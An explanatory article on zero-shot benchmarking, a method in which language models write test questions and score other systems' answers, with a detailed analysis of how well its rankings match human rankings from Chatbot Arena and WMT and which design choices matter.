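# Zero-shot benchmarking: language models that write and mark their own tests

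## What is zero-shot benchmarking, and how does it work?

Zero-shot benchmarking (ZSB) compares AI systems by having a language model write the test questions and the same or another language model score the answers. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt; today's chatbots run on such models. A benchmark is a set of test items and a way of scoring them, which developers use to rank competing systems. In machine learning, "zero-shot" means doing a task without worked examples. The term fits here because the person who wants a benchmark supplies two prompts and no test data. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues presented the method in *Zero-shot Benchmarking* in April 2025 and revised the paper that October.

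José Pombal, Nuno M. Guerreiro, Ricardo Rei and André Martins wrote the paper while all four were at the translation company Unbabel. Guerreiro had earlier studied hallucinations in machine translation, where a system produces fluent text that has little to do with the original, and had helped create xCOMET, an automatic metric for translation quality. The ZSB paper compares the new method with established metrics, including xCOMET.

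### Why automate a test?

Paying people to write good test questions is expensive. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice science questions from domain experts, at over $120,000. Such a test is also useful only for a limited time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the leading models. Saturation may be good news if the models have mastered the task, but the test then gives little help in choosing between them. Fixed questions that are published online can also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory.

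A simple program can mark multiple-choice questions, but most of what people ask of a chatbot (advice, an explanation, a short story) has no single right answer. Translation researchers have spent years building metrics for their own open-ended task, but few other tasks have anything comparable. A common solution is to have a strong language model judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared such judges with 58 human experts and thousands of ordinary users, and found that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This automates the marking, but someone still has to write the questions.

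Chatbot Arena has the public both write the test and mark it. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. By the time of the ZSB paper, it had gathered over a million queries and become the usual reference for how well models serve ordinary users. Work on automatic judges, such as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), uses its votes as ground truth. But it needs many volunteers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, point out that it is hard to collect enough votes for new models quickly, and that most of the queries are simple, in English and only one round long. Pombal and colleagues add that a slow, public process does not suit developers who want to check an unfinished model, and that less popular tasks may never attract enough voters.

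In translation, the main source of human judgments is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its organisers hire professional translators to prepare the test texts, and professional translators also evaluate the submissions. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic rankings for the 2025 round in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but warned that the official ranking would replace them because it would use human evaluation, which they called more reliable. Because professionals must be paid, WMT covers a limited number of languages and few specialised kinds of translation. Pombal and colleagues check their own rankings against the human rankings from Chatbot Arena and WMT.

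Others had already tried to take people out of the process. Li and colleagues built ArenaHard by filtering 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena. They sorted the queries into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo rate each query on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. After discarding the weak queries and topics, they drew two queries from each of 250 remaining topics. A model judge compares each system's answers to these 500 hard questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The questions still come from real people, so the approach works only where many such queries are available.

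Zhao and colleagues removed that dependence in Auto-Arena. A model writes questions in eight categories, two systems debate each question over three rounds, and a committee of five other models discusses the debate and votes on a winner. Auto-Arena was fully automated before ZSB, but it covers only chat, in English with Chinese as a case study. Pombal and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for other languages and tasks, and they wanted to learn by experiment which parts of it matter.

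### One question, from draw to score

A benchmark for English chat starts with the meta prompt, a template with instructions for the generator, which is the model that writes the questions. The instructions are to write one challenging, open-ended question for a chatbot contest. The template has slots, which Pombal and colleagues call attributes, for the language, topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, imagined writer, writing proficiency and length. New random values fill the slots for each question.

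The lists behind the slots are long. They hold 81 topics, 25 of which are cities or countries, and these divide into 569 pairs of topic and subtopic. Difficulty has five levels, the highest being "arguably impossible to answer". There are 18 styles (poetic, technical and rushed among them), 12 kinds of writer, from children to experts, four levels of proficiency and four of length. The number of possible combinations is

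569 × 5 × 18 × 12 × 4 × 4 = 9,832,320,

which is the figure in the paper. (It is very slightly too high, because "modernism" stands twice in the list of subtopics for poetry.) A test set of 500 items uses about one combination in 20,000. The point of all this is to keep the questions from resembling one another, as they easily might if the generator received the same request 500 times, and the variety did turn out to improve the benchmark.

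One of the resulting items is a question about how the rise of electric cars "is disrupting traditional automotive supply chains and manufacturing processes". The answer had to give examples of the effect on tier-1 suppliers, the firms that sell parts directly to carmakers, and forecast which car technologies could be obsolete by 2030, with recent market trends as support. Pombal and colleagues print the question without the attributes that produced it. The subtopic may have been "electric vehicles", which their lists include under both the automotive industry and transportation, and the businesslike wording suggests that the style may have been one such as "analytical".

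The generator also writes a reference answer to the question, meant as an example of a good reply. It must put the question and the answer between separate pairs of fixed start and end markers so that a short program, the parser, can extract them and store them separately. Every system under test then receives only the question and answers in free text.

The second prompt, the judgment prompt, contains the question, one system's answer and a rubric for the judge to score the answer from 1 to 6. The criteria are accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance, plus evidence and balance where the question calls for them. For example, a highly accurate and thorough answer about electric cars, with good supporting evidence, should get a 5. An answer with some errors, some gaps and little evidence should get a 3, and one that is fundamentally wrong should get a 1. The prompt also includes a reminder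 that a long answer is not necessarily a good one, and a rule that an answer in the wrong language gets a 1. The judge has to write its reasons before giving the score.

The framework allows the judgment prompt to include a reference answer, but Pombal and colleagues mostly left it out, and the chat prompt printed in their paper contains only the question and the answer being judged. So if a reply to the electric-car question names a supplier that has closed a gearbox plant, or cites last year's sales figures, the judge can check the claim only against what it learned in training. It could well accept a confident falsehood, which is one reason the method needs to be checked against human opinion.

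A system's result is the average of the judge's scores for its answers to all 500 items, and systems are ranked from the highest average to the lowest. Scoring each answer on its own is called direct assessment. Earlier automatic benchmarks for chat mostly used pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. With 22 systems and 500 questions, direct assessment takes 11,000 judgments, while comparing every pair of systems takes 115,500. Comparing each system with one baseline, as in ArenaHard, avoids most of the extra judgments, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Under direct assessment, adding a new system takes 500 more judgments and leaves the older scores unchanged.

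### The standard set-up and its cost

Pombal and colleagues made 16 datasets of 500 items each. Four test general chat, in English, Chinese, French and Korean, eleven test translation, and one tests questions about images. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was among the best available at the time, as both generator and judge, and tested up to 22 systems on a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the systems tested in translation and images, so it may have favored its own answers when judging.

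Anthropic's *model deprecations* page gives October 22, 2025 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week before the date on the revised paper. The original configuration therefore probably cannot be rerun exactly. The questions are public, and Pombal and colleagues consider it a strength that users can replace the generator or judge with a newer model. But doing so in effect creates a new benchmark, which may not agree with human rankings as well as the old one did.

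Writing the English test set cost roughly $5, or about a cent per item. Pombal and colleagues compare this with $500 for ArenaHard and more than $100,000 for GPQA. The $500 is Li and colleagues' estimate for having GPT-4-Turbo rate all 200,000 candidate queries, but they estimated that the open model Llama-3-70B could do the same job for around $45, with a similar gain in benchmark quality. Scoring the answers is a separate expense. For ArenaHard it comes to about $20 per tested model, so scoring 25 models costs as much as rating the queries with GPT-4-Turbo. The money spent on GPQA paid for questions written by experts, each with a fixed correct answer, which ZSB does not provide. ZSB can produce new questions for almost nothing in a language or on a task for which nobody has collected any.

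### Translation, images and safety scores

Adapting the method to a new task requires rewriting the two prompts and, if the format changes, the parser. For translation, slots for a source and a target language replace those for difficulty, writer and proficiency. The generator writes an original passage in the source language and a reference translation. In one English–Czech item, the passage is a short paragraph on how historians examine primary sources, and the tested systems are told to translate it into Czech. Nine of the eleven language pairs start from English; the other two are Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese. The rubric still has six levels, but its criteria now include fidelity to the source, grammar, natural flow and consistent terminology. The judge again evaluates the translation against the source passage, without the reference.

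The image version has no attributes, and its variety comes from the pictures. Pombal and colleagues picked these at random from TextVQA, a collection of images with questions about them, and discarded the questions. The generator receives a picture and must write a question that requires both looking and reasoning. The question must not describe the picture or be answerable without seeing it. For a photograph of a craft beer label, the generator asked how the design, name and imagery build a brand identity, and which drinkers the brewery might be aiming at. The rubric rewards attention to visual detail, sound reasoning and insight beyond the obvious. The judgment prompt for images also mentions a comparison with the reference answer, but the printed template has no place for one, so the mention looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

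Every item in all 16 datasets also has a short description and a safety score from 1 to 6, again from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score applies only to the question and reflects, for instance, how likely it is to draw out harmful content or personal data. Pombal and colleagues added it because synthetic benchmarks rarely come with the documentation that researchers expect of other datasets. Most items score 5 or 6. Only 23 of the 8,000 score 3 or lower, and 21 of those are chat questions.

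In one of the chat questions with a score of 2 ("risky"), a bored child asks where in Sydney to find free candy, games and rollercoasters at three in the morning, before their parents wake up. Nobody asked the generator for a dangerous question. The list of topics includes Sydney and the list of writers includes children, so a draw that combined them with low writing proficiency would be enough to explain it. Pombal and colleagues do not regard the scores as a complete safeguard, and they advise users to review the generated items before using them.

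## How closely did its rankings match human rankings?

ZSB ranked 84 to 86% of pairs of chat systems in the same order as voters on Chatbot Arena, depending on the language. For questions about images, the figure was 85 or 86%. For translation, ZSB agreed with WMT's professional evaluators on 79% of pairs. Random guessing would give about 50%. How good these results are depends on how well older tests do with the same systems and how reliable the human rankings are.

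### Counting pairs

Pombal and colleagues measure agreement by pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs of systems that the benchmark puts in the same order as the human ranking. It is a rescaled form of Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. If there are no ties,

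tau = 2 × accuracy − 1,

so an accuracy of 0.5 means a tau of 0, or no relation between the rankings.

The French result is easy to check by hand, because only 12 systems took part. In the order of the human ranking, from best to worst, their ranks in ZSB are

1, 4, 2, 10, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 9, 11, 12.

ZSB reverses a pair wherever a larger number comes before a smaller one. The 4 comes before the 2 and the 3 (two reversed pairs), the 10 before the 3, 6, 5, 8, 7 and 9 (six), the 6 before the 5 (one), and the 8 before the 7 (one). With 10 of the 66 pairs reversed, the accuracy is 56/66 = 0.8485 and tau is 0.697.

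Six of the ten errors involve Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is fourth in the human ranking and tenth in ZSB's. Without it, ZSB would have 51 of 55 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.927. ZSB also ranked it last in Chinese and Korean, although voters placed it 16th of 22 in Chinese and 10th of 13 in Korean. In English the two rankings nearly agree on it (fourth and sixth). Its lower ZSB ranks outside English may be due to a rule in the judgment prompt that gives a 1 to any answer in the wrong language, which would lower the scores of a model that often replied in English.

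### Chat in four languages

For comparison, Pombal and colleagues ranked the same systems by standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, with five tests in English, two in Chinese, four in French and two in Korean. They combined the tests in two ways, by averaging each system's scores and by averaging its ranks (the Borda count). Averaging ranks keeps a test with widely varying scores from dominating the result.

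They also used M-ArenaHard, which consists of ArenaHard's 500 queries and Google Translate's translations of them into other languages. They kept ZSB's judging method and changed only the questions. They regarded the result as an upper bound for ZSB because the queries came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, which was also the source of the human ranking.

The table shows how many pairs each method put in the same order as the voters.

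| Language | Systems | Pairs | ZSB | Standard tests, averaged | Standard tests, Borda count | M-ArenaHard | ZSB's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 231 | 198 | 191 | 205 | 209 | 0.8571 |
| Chinese | 22 | 231 | 193 | 191 | 197 | 208 | 0.8355 |
| French | 12 | 66 | 56 | 50 | 48 | 55 | 0.8485 |
| Korean | 13 | 78 | 66 | 62 | 64 | 72 | 0.8462 |

Pombal and colleagues write that ZSB outperforms standard benchmarks in all four languages. It does when the benchmarks' scores are simply averaged, though by only two pairs in Chinese. When they are combined by Borda count, which averages ranks instead of scores, they beat ZSB in English and Chinese but lose to it in French and Korean. In English, switching from mean scores to mean ranks on five existing tests gained 14 pairs, twice ZSB's lead over the average. So where several decent tests already exist, as in English, changing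 how their results are combined may help more than adding a new benchmark. ZSB looks more useful in French and Korean, but those are also the languages with the fewest systems.

No single English test matched the human rankings better than ZSB. The closest was IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. It agreed with the human ranking on 196 pairs of models, while the expensive GPQA agreed on only 168. The paper contradicts itself on Korean. Its main results list 68 pairs for the best single test, two more than for ZSB, but the better of the two Korean tests in the appendix has only 62.

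In French, the generated benchmark beat M-ArenaHard, the supposed upper bound, by a single pair, 56 to 55, and swapping two adjacent systems would erase that lead. In the other languages, M-ArenaHard leads by 11, 15 and 6 pairs. Both benchmarks used the same judging method, so the difference must come from the questions. Real queries, selected for difficulty, usually reproduced the voters' order better than generated ones did.

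The choice of topics may explain part of this. Pombal and colleagues had a Llama model sort the ZSB and ArenaHard questions into categories. It classed 253 of ArenaHard's 500 questions as coding, but none of ZSB's in any of the four languages. In ZSB's English set, 420 of the 500 questions ask for advice, brainstorming or creative writing, compared with 118 in ArenaHard. Only nine call for mathematical reasoning, compared with 41 in ArenaHard. ZSB therefore tested a narrower range of skills than Chatbot Arena users ask for. Pombal and colleagues point out that a user could easily change the prompts to produce coding questions. That seems right, but they report no experiment showing how much this would narrow the gap.

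The overall accuracy also depends on which systems are compared. The English list runs from a model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to models with more than 70 billion, so many of the pairs are easy to rank. The ranks in the paper's appendix show that ZSB's order matches the voters' on 104 of the 105 pairs at least eight places apart in the human ranking, but on only 12 of the 21 pairs next to each other, which is close to chance. ZSB can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but its order is little help to a developer who wants to know which of two similar models is better.

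Some of those adjacent systems may be practically tied among voters, in which case there is no right order. Pombal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, so it is hard to say how many of the 33 reversed pairs in English are real mistakes, or how much a lead of two or four pairs over another method means. The pairs are also not independent, so one misplaced system can produce most of the errors, as happened with Llama 3 70B in French.

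### Translation

The human ranking for translation comes from the 2024 round of WMT. Between four and seven systems took part in each of the eleven language pairs, which gives 143 pairwise comparisons. ZSB got 113 of them right, an accuracy of 0.790. Specialised metrics did slightly better, with accuracies of 0.811 to 0.832. xCOMET and MetricX-24, which compare each translation with a professional's reference translation, both got 119 right. AutoRank, the combination of two older metrics that WMT's organisers used, got 117. CometKiwi, which works without a reference, got 116.

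The metrics had an advantage because they scored translations of the same texts that the human evaluators used, while ZSB generated its own passages. Coming within six comparisons of the best metrics is still a good result for a method that needs no professional translators. However, Pombal and colleagues changed both the texts and the scoring method, so the remaining gap could come from the generated passages or from the judge. Running the judge on the WMT texts as well could have shown which.

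The results differ widely between language pairs. For English–German, ZSB got 13 of 21 comparisons right (0.62), while MetricX-24 got 17. Across all language pairs, ZSB got six fewer right than MetricX-24, so English–German accounts for four of those six. For English–Icelandic, ZSB got every comparison right (1.00), but it had only four systems to rank. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would be fully correct about 4% of the time. Neither score is a reliable guide to how well ZSB would rank a new set of systems in the same language pair.

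(The figures for two other language pairs look swapped. The appendix gives ZSB 0.87 for Czech–Ukrainian, which has ten comparisons and so allows only multiples of 0.1, and 0.90 for English–Czech, which has 15. The total is unaffected.)

WMT is a strong standard for comparison because its evaluators are professionals, but it ranks few systems per language pair. The order of two closely matched systems might have been reversed with different texts or evaluators, and one such reversal changes the accuracy by 5 to 17 points.

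### Questions about images

The image benchmark covers 12 systems, and the human ranking comes from the vision section of Chatbot Arena. In the first version of the paper, Pombal and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.8485, or 56 of 66 pairs. The revised version reports 0.8636, or 57 pairs, but the ranks printed in its appendix still give 56. Those ranks also give a Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.867, while the revised paper reports 0.881. Pombal and colleagues probably updated the results but not the list of ranks.

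The difference matters little for the comparison with standard tests. Eight of them together, whether averaged or combined by Borda count, got 54 pairs right, so ZSB leads by two or three. One of the eight, MMMU, got 57 on its own, so it is either level with ZSB or one pair ahead, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best of them.

ZSB's ranking differs most visibly from the voters' on Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, a model for text and images. Voters ranked it ninth, but ZSB ranked it last, below the 11-billion-parameter model of the same family. This difference accounts for three of the ten reversed pairs in the printed ranking.

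### How reliable is Chatbot Arena?

If the human ranking contains errors, a perfect benchmark will disagree with it, and a benchmark with the same errors will look better than it is. Chatbot Arena avoids one source of error by hiding the models' names until visitors have voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, so a famous name cannot influence them.

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system *i* a single strength θᵢ. The probability that voters prefer system *i* to system *j* is

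1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

and Arena chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two systems that never met can still be compared through common opponents. This works only if the conditions stay roughly the same and enough comparisons link the systems.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena did not meet these conditions. They examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their best-known finding is that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This is a minor problem for ZSB's chat results, because all the systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none belongs to the Llama 4 family. It could matter more for the image results, where four of the 12 systems are OpenAI's.

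Retired models are a more serious concern for ZSB. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, including 87.8% of the open-weight ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old votes while the questions change. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the final order. ZSB's English list includes models from 2023, such as Llama 2 70B, and others from late 2024, so Arena probably ranked some pairs indirectly, using votes on different mixes of questions. Pombal and colleagues used a separate Arena ranking for each language, which removes the effect of changes in the mix of languages but not in the mix of topics.

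Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model, varying only the amount of Arena data. The version with none won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was slightly lower. Developers with access to Arena data can therefore improve results on Arena-style questions without building a better model overall. M-ArenaHard takes its questions from Arena, so it may reward the same specialised training, and this may partly explain why it agrees with the voters more closely than ZSB does.

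Arena rejected much of the criticism in a public reply. It wrote that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It calculated that 50 private tests raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. Arena also objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard and a model judge instead of human votes. That is a fair objection to conclusions about Arena scores, but not to the point about M-ArenaHard, which uses the same questions and also relies on a model judge.

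Arena and its critics disagree less than they seem to about the share of open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and said its critics had put it at 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and it rises to 38.6% when other open-weight models are included.

Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies of a model to Arena and received different scores, for example 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise, because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 to 27 points either way, overlap. This is a good defence of Arena's statistics, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses Arena as a yardstick. If two copies of the same model can score 15 points apart, the order of two different models with a similar gap and similar intervals means very little, yet pairwise accuracy counts that pair as fully as any other. Arena did not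 dispute the argument about retired models and promised to mark them clearly.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics, including the first author, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena and appear in ZSB's chat rankings. Arena has since become a substantial business, with annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

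Later studies tested how much the Arena ranking depends on individual votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, could change the top model by removing only five of 57,477 Arena votes, or by reversing three. In the vision section, which supplied ZSB's human ranking for images, they had to remove 50 of 29,849 votes or reverse 25.

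These are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, Kendall's tau for the whole ranking barely changed. Pairwise accuracy is the same measure on another scale, so the overall order that ZSB tries to match is more robust than first place, at least when a few votes change at random. Replacing the voters with a model would not necessarily help, since Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on model judges were generally no more robust than those based on crowdsourced votes.

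Other work questions whether a single score per model can represent voters' preferences. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did noticeably worse in some languages, which supports Pombal and colleagues' decision to use separate rankings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that models that resemble each other violate the assumption of a single strength per model. ZSB's list includes many similar models, such as three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The effect is probably limited, because pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the systems, not the size of the gaps between them.

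A harder problem is that rankings based on preferences favor answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026). ZSB's judge, which usually has no reference answer to check against, has the same weakness. When human voters and the judge both reward the same falsehood, their agreement counts in ZSB's favor.

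## Which design choices make such a benchmark better or worse?

Pombal and colleagues ran ablations, rebuilding their chat benchmark many times with one part changed and comparing each new ranking with the human one. The variety of the questions and the choice of judge made the most difference, while the scoring method and the number of questions beyond the first hundred mattered much less.

Small differences in these tests may be noise. In English, each of the 231 pairs accounts for 0.43 percentage points of accuracy. The standard set-up scores 0.853 in the ablations, one pair below its main result. When Pombal and colleagues reworded the meta prompt twice and built new benchmarks, accuracy across the three versions had a standard deviation of 0.9 points in English, 0.3 in Chinese, 1.8 in French and 0.7 in Korean. Three versions are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap of a point or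 two could come from new wording and new questions.

### Variety and size

To test the effect of variety, Pombal and colleagues first gave the generator only a topic, then added the subtopic, and then the remaining attributes, such as difficulty and style. The largest gain in accuracy from the fuller prompts was 6 points or slightly more, or about 14 pairs. The remaining attributes were added together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Giving the judge a reference answer as well brought only a marginal gain.

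Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. Their system, BenchMaker, generates questions with fixed correct answers, and they checked how closely 21 models' scores on these questions matched their scores on tests written by people. Adding random attributes to a simple prompt raised the correlation from 0.654 to 0.747 in mathematics, but only from 0.867 to 0.890 in language understanding and from 0.844 to 0.858 in commonsense reasoning.

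When attributes were used in mathematics, fewer of the generated answers were correct. The wording also became more varied, but the models' patterns of right and wrong answers did not. Yuan and colleagues concluded that surface variety does not by itself make a test better at distinguishing between models. The same may be true of some of ZSB's attributes, since a question in a poetic style and one in a rushed style can easily test the same skill.

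As the benchmark grew, accuracy in English rose steeply over the first 100 questions and gained only about 2.5 points more by 500. Simple statistics help explain this. Suppose one system is truly better by 0.1 on the six-point scale, and the difference between the two systems' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. The better system then comes out ahead about 84% of the time with 100 questions and 99% of the time with 500. More questions therefore help with close pairs, but they can't correct errors in the human ranking or a judge whose taste differs from the voters'. The small gain after 100 questions suggests that most of the remaining disagreement comes from these two sources.

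Adding questions helped BenchMaker for longer than it helped ZSB. BenchMaker's correlation with a human-written test of language understanding rose from 0.898 with 125 questions to 0.940 with 250 and 0.969 with 500. This may be partly because an answer marked only right or wrong carries less information than a score from 1 to 6. A hundred questions may be enough for a rough ranking with ZSB, but that result comes from one task in one language.

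### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

Pombal and colleagues compared direct assessment with two pairwise schemes on the English questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Direct assessment had an accuracy of 0.853. Ranking systems by how often they beat GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.827, which means it ordered six fewer pairs of systems correctly. ArenaHard's method, with Claude's own answers as the baseline, reached 0.844, or two fewer pairs than direct assessment.

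The paper also compared every system with every other, using the cheaper Llama 3.3 70B as judge. This gave 0.814, against a reported 0.835 for direct assessment by the same judge. But another table gives 0.818 for what appears to be the same direct assessment, which would reduce its lead from five pairs to one. The results support the paper's modest conclusion that direct assessment is a viable alternative, but they are too close to show that it is better.

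A benchmark's judge can compare answers or score each one separately. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges were more accurate when comparing, and BenchMaker uses a comparison to settle conflicts between two worked solutions. But a judge's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that write code, uses separate scores for this reason. Its judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with human scores on 450 pieces of code. Separate scoring also takes far less computation when there are many systems, so it seems a sensible default.

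### Seven generators and seven judges

For the largest ablation, Pombal and colleagues took seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as generator and as judge in every combination, which makes 49 benchmarks per language. (The appendix labels two of the grids "Chinese". The second is the Korean one, since its values are all multiples of 1/78 and only Korean has 78 pairs.)

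The table shows each judge's pairwise accuracy, averaged over the seven generators.

| Judge | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.683 | 0.774 | 0.688 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.694 | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.737 | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
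| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.784 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.784 | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.784 |

The 3B model is the worst judge in every language, but above that size a larger judge is not reliably a better one. In English, accuracy rises up to 32B and then stops rising. In Chinese, the 7B model is the best judge on average and also produced the best single result, 0.883 on questions from the 72B model. In Korean, the 14B and 32B models do better than the 72B. Pombal and colleagues say that judges "must be somewhat large", which is fair as a warning against the smallest model.

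Writing the questions seems to need less ability than judging the answers. In English, the averages for the best and worst generators differ by less than 5 points, while those for the best and worst judges differ by 11. Questions from the 3B Qwen model gave slightly better rankings on average than those from the 72B model in Chinese and French, and equally good ones in Korean. This may be partly because the meta prompt supplies the topic, style and difficulty, which leaves the generator a fairly simple task. Yuan and colleagues found something similar in mathematics with BenchMaker. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini did almost equally well as generators (correlations of 0.933 and 0.931), though GPT-4o cost about 16 times as much per question.

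Llama 3.3 in Korean is the big exception. When it wrote the questions, accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 depending on the judge, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 when Claude wrote them. At 0.31, 54 of the 78 pairs were in the wrong order, which is much worse than guessing. Pombal and colleagues note that Llama lags in Korean but don't examine the questions for the cause. Testing Llama only in English, Chinese and French would not have revealed the problem.

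Llama was also the judge in the best result in any language. On Claude's French questions, it got 62 of 66 pairs right (0.939), compared with 55 for M-ArenaHard. But this is the highest of 49 French results, and the same judge scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the other generators' questions, so the score is probably at least partly luck.

The original combination, with Claude in both roles, beat all 48 alternatives in English. In Chinese, 25 of the 48 did better than Claude, as did 7 in French and 10 in Korean. These results are good news for anyone who wants to use open models, which can be cheaper and don't disappear when a company retires them. Pombal and colleagues also write that Qwen beats the average of the standard benchmarks in every language, but this depends on which Qwen models are combined. In English, the 72B model in both roles falls two pairs short of that average, and the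 best all-Qwen combination beats it by only one.

### Do judges do better on questions from their own family?

Judges have at most a weak advantage on questions written by models from their own family. Pombal and colleagues report that Qwen judges from 7B upwards often do better on questions from Qwen models than on Claude's. Four such judges and five Qwen generators give 20 comparisons in each language, and the Qwen questions gave the higher accuracy in 11 of them in English, 12 in Korean, 5 in French and 2 in Chinese. The advantage in Korean isn't specific to Qwen judges, because Llama also did better on four of the five Qwen sets than on Claude's. Llama never did better on its own questions than on Claude's.

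They suggest this happens because judges more often produce output in the required format when the questions come from their own family. A program can't read a judge's score if the format is wrong. The paper's table of failure rates for English appears to contradict this explanation. As labelled, it shows practically no failures on questions from Claude or Llama, whichever model is judging, and failure rates of 0.3 to 1.3% on questions from Qwen.

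The labels for generator and judge may be swapped. If so, Claude and Llama never fail as judges, larger Qwen judges fail less often than smaller ones, and Qwen judges fail less often on Qwen's questions than on Claude's. That pattern is more natural and fits the explanation, but the explanation is still weak. The 3B Qwen judge's failure rate would fall the most, from 1.34% on Claude's questions to between 0.64% and 0.83% on Qwen's, yet in English it ranked systems less accurately on all five Qwen sets than on Claude's. Failures this rare are also unlikely to change the rankings much.

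### How good are the questions and reference answers?

The revised paper adds checks on the generated material. Between 95.8% (English) and 99.6% (French) of the items followed the attributes in the meta prompt. The reference answers did less well. On a scale from 1 to 6, only 7.4% were perfect in English, 26.8% in Chinese, 5.2% in French and 2.0% in Korean, though most of the rest got a 5. This has little effect on the main results, which mostly didn't use references, but it would matter to someone who used them as an answer key.

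Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all this grading and had also written the questions and the references, so errors caused by gaps in its knowledge would probably go unnoticed at both stages. A different model can also miss many errors. When Yuan and colleagues reviewed 80 BenchMaker items by hand, they found six faulty ones, three with wrong answers and three with confusing questions. A model judge flagged five items, but only three of them were among the six.

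Difficulty is especially hard to check by reading, because a question can look as hard as the prompt demanded and still be easy for the systems under test. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for questions at set levels of difficulty and compared these levels with how often the 21 models got the questions wrong. The correlation was only 0.115 in mathematics and 0.037 in language understanding. It rose to about 0.45 when they had the generator attempt its own questions several times and used its error rate as the difficulty label. ZSB's difficulty attribute may therefore control difficulty less well than its five levels suggest, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be better than GPT-4o mini at writing questions of a requested difficulty.

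### Do the benchmarks improve as models do?

Pombal and colleagues expect ZSB to improve as users swap in newer models. They tested this directly with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as both generator and judge. Compared with Llama 3.3 in both roles, accuracy rose from 0.779 to 0.844 in English, from 0.818 to 0.879 in French and from 0.551 to 0.821 in Korean, but fell slightly in Chinese, from 0.827 to 0.818. The Korean gain mostly reflects a failure specific to the older model. Maverick also did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every language except French. Comparing two models from one company gives only weak evidence of a general trend.

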